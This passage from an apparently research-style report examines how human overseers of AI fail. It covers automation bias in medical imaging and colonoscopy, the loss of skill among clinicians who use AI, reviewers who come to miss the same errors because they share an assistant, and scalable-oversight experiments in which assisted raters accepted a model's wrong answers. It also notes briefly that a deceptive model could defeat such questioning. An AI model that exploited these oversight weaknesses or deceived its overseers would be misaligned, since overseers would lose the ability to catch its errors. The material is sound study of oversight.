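| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Once it was removed, their detection rate returned to its starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients such as age and inflammatory bowel disease. The unadjusted rate, 36.3%, was higher than at the start, but the later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which these doctors found polyps less often. The doctors had neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it, unlike the call-centre workers, who stayed faster during outages. The experienced doctors' detection rate hardly changed at any stage.

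Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so a modest change in this group could have gone unnoticed. The result for the experienced doctors is firmer. Allowing for chance, their odds of finding a polyp could have been up to 24% lower after AI than before it. A small loss is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, is unlikely.

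Pedersen and colleagues think a difference in design may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore wear off once people stop using AI, as a habit would. The studies also counted different things, which may also help explain the conflict. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the change as before it, so the growths they missed were probably less dangerous, and some would have been too small for the Norwegian study to count.

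These studies give little evidence that AI permanently damages experienced doctors' ability to spot polyps. The Polish arrangement is more relevant to an overseer, though, because she is still using the AI when she checks it.

### When the advice on the screen is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists follow bad advice when reading mammograms. For each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from AI, then gave their own on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggested ratings wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the results by radiologists' level of experience.

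*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, correct advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Aneurysm-free scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, false AI flag |
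|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 80% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | about 80% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | about 80% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Correct advice probably helped some readers do better than they would have alone, and some readers would have made the same mistakes without advice. So the drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm wrong advice did compared with no advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* has a similar problem. It tested trainee radiologists and counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have given that answer anyway.

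The aneurysm experiment avoids this problem because the same people also read the same scans without AI. Novices clearly over-relied on the AI, rating 19 of 30 readings normal on their own but only 7 of 30 after it raised a false flag. The most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 normal both times. But each group supplied only 30 readings, so the evidence that the AI didn't affect experienced readers is much weaker than the evidence that it strongly affected novices.

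Experience helped in both experiments, perhaps because experts form a firm view before the advice can sway them. But even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more than half the time after bad advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even when the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In a pathology study, an AI assistant improved results overall but misled readers on hard cases, a problem that average accuracy would have hidden.

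Doctors' accounts suggest that AI advice influences them in more than one way. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A doctor can therefore become more confident in her answer because the AI agrees with it, without looking at the image again.

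Doctors may also feel pressure to agree with the AI because agreeing seems safer. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre, imagined a doctor who overrules the AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. None of these experiments put a reader's career at stake, so they can't measure how strong this pressure is, but it would make doctors even more likely to accept the advice.

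Interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists suggest that reliance on AI may vary over a career. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, found that early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while mid-career doctors looked for polyps themselves and used the software as a safety net. Most late-career doctors had stopped using it because they found the frequent false alarms distracting and saw little benefit. Turning the software off protects a doctor from its bad advice, but she then no longer oversees it.

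A doctor can check a false flag, but when the AI misses a growth, nothing appears on the screen. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) found that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer. A miss combines the two risks, because an endoscopist whose software has overlooked a polyp is working unaided, like the Polish doctors on their days without AI, but unlike them she believes the software is helping her.

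### Doctors who consult language models

Detection software marks a place on an image, while a language model can suggest a diagnosis and generate arguments for it. This gives a doctor more to evaluate and more that could mislead her.

Sánchez identified only one randomised trial of language models in open-ended diagnosis, where the doctor has to work out what is wrong from a whole case description. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on these written cases, so the physicians who had access to it would have scored much higher if they had copied its answers.

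Clinicians can also rely too much on AI advice, though that was not the problem there. Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled even physicians with training in AI literacy. Knowing that these systems make mistakes apparently did not help them enough to recognise a particular one.

The two results are compatible. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad may ignore some of the good and accept some of the bad. If she accepts nine in ten of an AI's suggestions whether they are right or wrong, she and the AI may be very accurate together, but she is doing little to oversee it. The useful measure is the gap between how often she accepts correct advice and how often she accepts wrong advice, which a trial can measure only if it includes both.

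Newer models diagnose better than GPT-4. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) mentions a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed trained physicians at tasks including emergency-room triage. A better model will expose fewer patients to wrong suggestions, but a doctor who has seen a hundred correct suggestions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct and little recent practice at catching errors.

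Even a doctor who examined every case carefully would miss some faults in an AI tool. Sánchez describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not exposed the problem. A clinician sees one alarm at a time, and any single alarm can be reasonable even if the tool is poor overall.

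### How a team can improve while its members get worse

The strongest evidence in favour of AI in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

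Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so AI helped find more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. According to Sánchez, AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The 80.5% is the share of cancers found at screening, out of a total that also includes interval cancers, which are found between screenings or within two years of the last one. With AI, there were 6.4 cancers found at screening and 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. Without AI, the figures were 5.0 and 1.76. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the drop in interval cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

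Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start. Some of the extra cancers found would presumably have appeared after the trial's follow-up ended, so finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis of this kind or deaths from breast cancer. The trial is still far better evidence than a simulated reading test, because it followed real patients and counted the cancers that screening missed.

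In colonoscopy, the benefit to the team is less certain. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals in which AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level. But in a German trial described in heise online's *Colonoscopy study*, ten doctors who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without, not a significant difference. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

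The Swedish result is compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. The trial measured how well radiologists and AI performed together when the AI made its usual mistakes at its usual rate, while the mammography experiment measured how readers performed on cases where the advice was wrong. If such cases are rare, readers can do very badly on them even though readers and AI together do better overall.

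The trial also does not show what happened to the radiologists' own skill, because it did not test them without AI afterwards. They may have lost none of it, but a team's results can improve even if its members' unaided skill falls. As an invented example with totals close to the Swedish ones, suppose the AI marks 80 of every 100 cancers and misses 20.

| Reader (invented figures) | Finds, of the 80 the AI can mark | Finds, of the 20 it misses | Total found |
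|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| After years with AI, AI on | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| After years with AI, AI off | 56 | 5 | 61 |

Without the AI, the reader now finds 61 cancers, down from 74, but with it she finds 81. The AI's marks more than make up for her lost skill because it can mark most cancers. A patient with cancer is better off under this arrangement as long as the software keeps working. A hospital could reasonably accept it and keep a plan for breakdowns.

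The trade-off looks different if the reader's job is to check the AI. The AI has already found the 80 cancers it marks, so her contribution as a check is the cancers she finds that it missed, and that number has halved from 10 to 5. The hospital also depends on those finds to learn what the software misses, so her decline will make the software look better than it is.

Under the Swedish procedure, if the AI mistakenly rates a mammogram with a cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist is likely to read it, with no mark to guide her and no second reader who might have caught the error. The trial shows that the procedure works well overall despite this, which is an excellent reason to use AI in screening. But the trial doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's errors.

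### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

All 19 Polish doctors already had the skill they stood to lose, but a trainee who has always worked with AI may never develop it. Tanner quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health-system executive who once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic methods would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer methods can deal with many of the complications.

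That is a fair answer for surgery, and it may also hold for some diagnostic skills. It is less reassuring for an overseer, who has to handle whatever the system still gets wrong. She can safely do without a skill only if the system has become reliable at the work that skill was meant to check, and whoever establishes that reliability needs the skill to do so.

Losing a skill and never acquiring it also call for different studies. A before-and-after test can reveal a lost skill, but a trainee who never acquired it has no earlier, higher score for comparison, and her results with AI may improve every year. Researchers have to compare her with trainees who learned without AI, who will become harder to find as the software spreads.

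Recovery also differs. If the Polish doctors had merely changed their habits, they might return to normal soon after they stopped using the software. A doctor who never learned to search the bowel systematically would have to learn it from someone who still has the skill.

There is still little evidence on such trainees. The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. This Norwegian group's unaided detection was no better after the AI phase than before it, although about 17 months had passed on average. The software might have slowed their learning, but Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that trained without AI, and they cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after about 300 examinations anyway. By contrast, Okumura's team cite a study by Orzeszko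 and colleagues (2025), which reports that using the software in initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. That study compared trainees retrospectively, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

What trainees learn from the software may matter as much as how much they learn. Barkun and colleagues found that early-career doctors often respond even to marks on tiny growths that may not be clinically significant, and they warn that heavy reliance on the software can overshadow a doctor's own ability to recognise patterns. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to be taught specifically about serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the software's benefit for these lesions is smaller or inconsistent. Trainees who learn what to look for from the same product's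 marks could therefore all end up weakest at spotting the growths it is least able to find.

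## Whether people advised by the same AI think and err alike

Organisations often have several people check important work, so that one can catch what another misses. If those people all learned from the same AI system, or all use it while checking, they may tend to miss the same errors. A second or third opinion would then add less protection than it appears to.

### Why similar reviewers protect less

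Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of errors, and any reviewer who notices an error can stop it. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of errors. If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss 30%, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first misses.

Reviewers who share an AI assistant would probably fall in between. The coached reviewer in the earlier worked example missed 80% of shared errors, which the assistance did not reveal, and 5% of the rest. When a third of the AI's errors are shared, she misses 30% overall, the same as the reviewer who had no help. A team of coached reviewers, however, then misses many more errors than an unassisted team.

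| Reviewers (invented figures) | All miss an error: unassisted, independent | All miss an error: sharing one assistant | All miss an error: misses coincide completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.5% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 17.1% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3.6% | 30% |

Three coached reviewers catch nearly every error that the assistance reveals, but about half of the shared errors get past all three. If coached reviewers always missed the shared errors, ten of them together would let through 33% of all errors, only slightly less than the 37% for a single reviewer.

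AI help also starts to do harm at a lower proportion of shared errors when an organisation relies on several people. A single reviewer missed more errors with AI help once more than a third of the errors were shared. For a team of three, the break-even proportion, s, is about 5%, found by solving 0.512s + 0.000125(1 − s) = 0.027.

Coaching also makes majority voting less effective. If three unassisted reviewers vote on whether there is an error, they will let through about 22% of errors. Three coached reviewers will let through about 30%, which is no better than one coached reviewer working alone.

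These figures overstate how well the unassisted team would do, because people's misses are never fully independent. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. A shared AI matters to the extent that it adds to this existing similarity.

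### Similar style, similar opinions and similar errors

People who use the same AI can become more alike in how they write, what they believe or which mistakes they make. Only similar mistakes directly weaken a check. Two reviewers might use identical phrases, or share a view on the death penalty, and still catch different mistakes in a legal brief.

Similar opinions among raters can weaken oversight indirectly. A contested issue may have no agreed right answer, so a developer may want raters who disagree about whether an AI system's answer is fair. If the AI has shifted all their opinions in the same direction, their agreement could hide a bias that disagreement would have exposed.

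Accurate reviewers often agree, so agreement alone is not a bad sign. Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of yes-or-no cases. To learn whether an AI has made people err alike, researchers therefore have to look at those people's mistakes, which is harder than comparing their prose.

### Stories and essays

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the third group's stories 8.1% higher for novelty than those of people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how suitable a story was for its readers. Less creative writers gained the most.

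The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used numerical vectors to compare each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, but they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range of similarity scores among the unaided writers.

GPT-4 generated ideas for each writer separately, so their stories seem to have converged because the model tends to produce similar ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the AI but the group produces a narrower range of stories. A team of reviewers could face the same dilemma if each caught more errors with an AI's help but the errors they missed became more alike.

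*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes similar results for brainstorming, citing Anderson, Shah and Kreminski's finding that ideas people produced with ChatGPT clustered more closely than ideas they produced without it. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI a variety of personas can reduce this clustering.

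A shared tool may also change some people's writing more than others'. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short texts on topics such as their favourite food and festival. About half had an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o. Its most common suggestions included pizza, sushi and Christmas, although it adapted when the writer had already mentioned something Indian.

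About 53% of the text in the Indian participants' AI-assisted essays came from the tool, compared with 42% for the Americans. The Indian participants also had to modify its suggestions slightly more often. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the tool pushed writing towards Western styles. An organisation that recruits reviewers from several countries because they notice different things could lose some of that variety if the reviewers all used such a tool. But people who write similar essays about food may still notice different errors, so this experiment can't show how large the loss would be.

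### Opinions

AI writing tools can also change what people think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions they gave in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) also found that people who wrote with a biased autocomplete tool then gave opinions closer to the tool's position. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be able to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

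Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Most people did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made little difference. If reviewers are also influenced by suggestions they do not accept, records of which suggestions they accepted would understate the AI's influence on them.

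*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for this. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant spent less effort on retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas. An overseer's job is to evaluate, but she also has to think of problems that nobody has pointed out. She could be so busy with the AI's list of concerns that she never starts her own.

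The best evidence against a large effect on opinions is an eight-week field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation with an AI.

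The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations, so Velez and colleagues think that experiments which assign people to such conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy.

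The covert chatbot could argue about the policy only when it came up, whereas the biased autocomplete tools made suggestions while people were writing about the issue itself. Researchers also surveyed the autocomplete users soon after they finished writing. These differences in exposure and timing could explain why a few minutes of autocomplete seemed to have a larger effect than eight weeks of covert argument.

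Overseers are more like the people who had the open conversation. An overseer has to read what the AI presents, while an ordinary chatbot user might avoid the subject. In a critique or explanation, the AI also openly argues for a conclusion about the case she is judging. However, she can often check a claim about a faulty calculation against the evidence, which is harder to do with an opinion about economic policy. The 21 points show that open AI arguments can be powerful, but they are not an estimate of how far an overseer would follow a wrong one.

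### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people learn an AI's mistakes. Volunteers looked at squares filled with dark and light cells that represented patients' tissue samples. They had to decide whether each patient had an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. Some saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, beside each sample. It was wrong whenever a sample had 40% dark and 60% light cells, and correct for every other mixture.

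In the first of three experiments, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples, some with an AI and others without. Those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, added a phase in which people who had worked with the AI continued without it.

| Group | 40/60 samples wrong, first phase | 40/60 samples wrong, second phase |
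|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was gone, people kept making its mistake. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI's answers.

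The details suggest that people learned a rule from the AI. Samples with 60% dark cells should be about as hard to judge as samples with 40%, but the AI had classified the 60% samples correctly. People who had worked with it later got only 1% or 2% of those samples wrong, fewer than general inattention should have produced. The volunteers also saw new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified an average of 3.72 out of five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.65 among people who had not used it yet. Those who had used it seem to have shifted the point at which they called a sample diseased.

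These people had learned a blind spot, in the sense used earlier for overseers. The effect could be much larger on a team than on one person. Suppose three people from the third experiment independently judged the same 40/60 sample without AI. If none of them had used the AI earlier, all three would be wrong about 0.03% of the time (0.07³). If all three had used it, they would all be wrong about 3.6% of the time (0.33³). That is about a hundred times as often, though each person's error rate would be only about five times as high. Vicente and Matute did not test teams, and this calculation assumes that nothing else links the three people's answers.

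The results varied widely between individuals. Some people probably adopted the AI's rule almost completely while others hardly changed, so a team might still include someone who would notice the error. But a manager could not identify that person by asking who had noticed the AI's mistakes, because in the third experiment about 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's recommendations, and many followed the recommendations anyway.

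Practising without the AI first did not protect people either, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. The participants' error rate on the 40/60 samples rose from 7% to 37% as soon as they started using the AI.

The second phase followed soon after the first, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. The task was also artificial, and the volunteers were not doctors and had little reason to care about imaginary patients. Still, Glickman and Sharot report in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves in a range of tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) also cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed their decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions.

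The same paper found that warning people about possible AI errors reduced the bias they picked up, whereas warnings barely helped in the autocomplete experiments. One possible reason is that a warned person can recheck which colour of cell is more common, but someone using the autocomplete tool has no similar way to find out which of her opinions it has changed.

### What reviewers look at

Scientific peer review is a closer comparison to oversight, because journals and conferences rely on several reviewers to find different faults in a paper. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, warn that a single review can still strongly influence the decision when reviewers are added, partly because early judgments may anchor later ones. An AI critique that every reviewer read first could have a similar effect by directing them all to the same strengths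 and weaknesses.

The critique may have directed all four readers to the same strengths and weaknesses. But the trial involved only one paper and different people from the original reviewers, so the closer agreement could be a coincidence. It is also unclear which scores were better. Wang, Spinde and colleagues argue that, at the time of review, nobody can establish qualities such as a paper's importance. If the original 3 came from a careless reader, the critique may have helped, but if that score came from the only reviewer who had spotted a fatal flaw, the agreement would be dangerous.

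Using several AI models would not necessarily give reviewers different things to look at. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two comments on the same paper made the same criticism 20.9% of the time when they came from different AI models, compared with 3.4% when they came from different people. Pairs of AI comments were also more likely to address the same part of a paper but criticise it for different reasons (20.2%, compared with 8.4% for people).

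Some of this overlap could be a good sign, since capable reviewers ought to notice the most obvious flaws. But journal editors who ask three people for reviews usually hope for three different sets of concerns. Even if each reviewer started from a different model's critique, they might still begin with many of the same concerns.

Coding shows a similar pattern. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine AI models. It found that at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and that the models all made broadly the same mistakes. Programmers who used different assistants could therefore still receive code with the same weaknesses.

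*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a study of a pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26, reports some of these concerns among people who have dealt with AI reviews. Survey respondents said that the reviews could mislead reviewers and decision-makers, and complained that they overemphasized minor issues. If every reviewer spends her time on the same minor issues, a serious problem is more likely to go unnoticed.

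### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go provide the strongest evidence that people can learn from AI without merely copying it. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo defeated a former world champion, and other superhuman programs became available over the next two years. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning.

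The quality of play changed relatively little for 66 years, then improved substantially after AI arrived. Players also departed from previously recorded sequences of moves earlier in their games. If everyone had simply memorised the same few openings from an AI, more games would have followed familiar sequences for longer.

Before AI arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' index of quality. Afterward, the gap shrank to about 0.09. Players were therefore trying new moves sooner and choosing them better.

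Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether memorising AI moves could explain the improvement:

- They looked only at moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total. These improved too.
- They looked at later parts of the opening, after almost every game had reached a position that no earlier game contained. Play improved there as well.
- They looked at replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer be useful. Those replies also got better.

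Go players seem to have learned something general about the game, much as some call-centre workers kept part of their improvement during outages. But overseers work under different conditions from Go players. Go players find out who won, so a bad idea borrowed from an AI eventually makes them lose games. They also compete with one another, which gives each player a reason to find moves her rivals do not expect. Overseers who all use the same assistant may never learn which errors they missed, and they gain little by looking where nobody else does.

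The study also could not detect every kind of shared mistake, because Shin and colleagues used one Go program, KataGo, to judge players who had learned from similar programs. If KataGo and those programs all overvalued the same kind of move, the players could have learned to overvalue it too, and KataGo would have scored this as an improvement.

### Measuring whether overseers miss the same errors

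The experiments on stories, opinions, tissue samples and Go did not measure how often overseers who share an assistant miss the same errors. Vicente and Matute came closest by showing that people who had used the same AI later made the same kind of mistake. But they tested people individually on a task with one planted bias, and did not report how often two people got the same sample wrong.

A direct measure would adapt Ghanem's ratio, which compares a reviewer's misses with an AI's errors, to pairs of people. Researchers would divide the share of errors that both reviewers miss by the share they would both miss if their failures were independent:

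ratio = P(both miss) / [P(first misses) × P(second misses)]

A ratio of 1 means that knowing whether one reviewer missed an error doesn't help predict whether the other did. For the two coached reviewers in the invented example, the ratio would be 21.5% divided by 9%, or about 2.4.

The ratio means little without a comparison, since some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Researchers could randomly assign pairs of reviewers to work with no AI, the same assistant, or different assistants, and give every pair the same material to check. If pairs with the same assistant had a higher ratio than unassisted pairs, the difference would show how much more alike the assistant had made them. The pairs with different assistants would show whether buying a second product helps. The material would need to include both the AI's own mistakes and mistakes from other sources, because reviewers might become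 more alike only on the AI's mistakes.

Such a study would have to be large. If two careful reviewers each missed 10% of errors independently, both would miss only one error in a hundred, so researchers would need hundreds or thousands of known errors to measure the overlap well. The study would also have to run for months to separate the effects of coaching from those of on-screen advice. A developer whose raters already judge the same answers with the same AI help could make a first estimate more easily, if experts working without that AI established which answers were wrong.

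## Whether assisted raters catch the AI's own errors

Several research teams have asked people to judge answers with an AI system's help, then counted how often those people accepted the system's mistakes. Because the researchers knew the right answers, these experiments come closest to testing what an overseer does. Most took each person only a few hours, so they are better evidence about advice on the case at hand than about long coaching.

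### An early success and another explanation for it

In an encouraging early study, *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people consult a language model while answering difficult questions that tested factual knowledge or understanding of long texts. According to Recchia and colleagues, these people did better than either the model alone or people working without it. Bowman and colleagues thought that methods such as cross-examining the model had helped.

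Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler possible explanation. People may have done well partly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data and in a replication.

A person using a model can outscore both the model and her unassisted self without finding a single flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose she knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-choice questions, and the model gets 60% right both on those questions and on the rest. If she guesses on the 70 she doesn't know, she will score about 48. If she accepts the model's answers on them instead, she will score 72. With a model that gets 95% right, the same strategy scores 96.5, but she adds only 1.5 points to the model's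 own score, down from 12.

The reanalysis does not prove that people worked this way. They may have talked longest about the hardest questions, which they would have been more likely to get wrong anyway. The strategy also doesn't explain the results on long texts, where people and models may have contributed different skills.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with people who knew little about the subjects being tested. They recruited 192 people online to answer four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Without help, participants were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. They could then question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answers were right for three of each person's four.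 They also gave participants questioning methods from the earlier study, such as asking for specific facts first and testing each option in a fresh conversation.

After questioning the model, people were right 71% of the time. They would have reached 75% by copying its direct answers.

The model's direct answer was wrong once for each person, or 192 times in all. People chose the right option in 72 of these cases (38%), compared with about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Random guessing on a two-choice question would be right half the time, so by that standard the conversations made people worse at judging the cases that matter most for oversight.

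Even the 72 successes overstate how many errors people caught. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no longer an error to catch. In 12 others, people had made a mistake in recording their answer, already knew the answer, looked it up elsewhere or learned nothing useful from the model. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, in which people drew out a contradiction or pieced the answer together by probing.

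Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes were consistent or one that was good at deceiving people. The most successful questioner held long conversations with the model. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate this approach on new questions, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because the extra steps let it correct itself. A model that no longer needed such prompting would gain less from it.

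Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, much like a single round of debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and they did not improve significantly more. But they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. This is one of the more hopeful findings about assistance, though it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. The opposing argument may have given people reasons for doubt that they could not have thought of themselves.

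These people also moved less towards the model's answers in general. The people who had not read the arguments did better on a standard score for probability estimates, because they placed more trust in a model that was usually right. A developer who chose raters by that score would have preferred the more deferential group.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The experiment with 106 freelancers, described at the start, gave people more time and let them check GPT-4's answers online. They still did no better than GPT-4 alone, which was right 75% of the time. Those who saw only its answer and reasoning were right 74% of the time, and those who also saw its list of things to look up were right 73% of the time.

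People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them, and more confident still after about twenty minutes of research, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Most arguments for a wrong answer contain some true statements, and people may have become surer of the conclusion each time they confirmed one.

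Another possible explanation is that a search may turn up the same misconception that misled the model, since language models learn largely from text on the internet. An honest person with no prior belief could then become confident in the same wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the wrong answers with a large group who looked into the same questions without seeing them.

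Recchia and colleagues had ten people research the questions with no AI help. This group was also right 73% of the time, but its members' scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw only GPT-4's answers and 6 for those who also saw its advice.

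If people mostly defer to the same model, their scores should cluster near the model's own, as they did here. The model may have raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered those of the strongest. But the ten were not part of the randomised comparison, and a few unusual people could account for the spread.

GPT-4's advice on what to look up did not help people catch its errors. In the first wave, people who received the advice did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% compared with 74%). In the second, when people had the bonus and more freedom over how long to spend, the difference disappeared. Experts had judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would guide a non-expert well, so following them may have left people less time for better ideas of their own.

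### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

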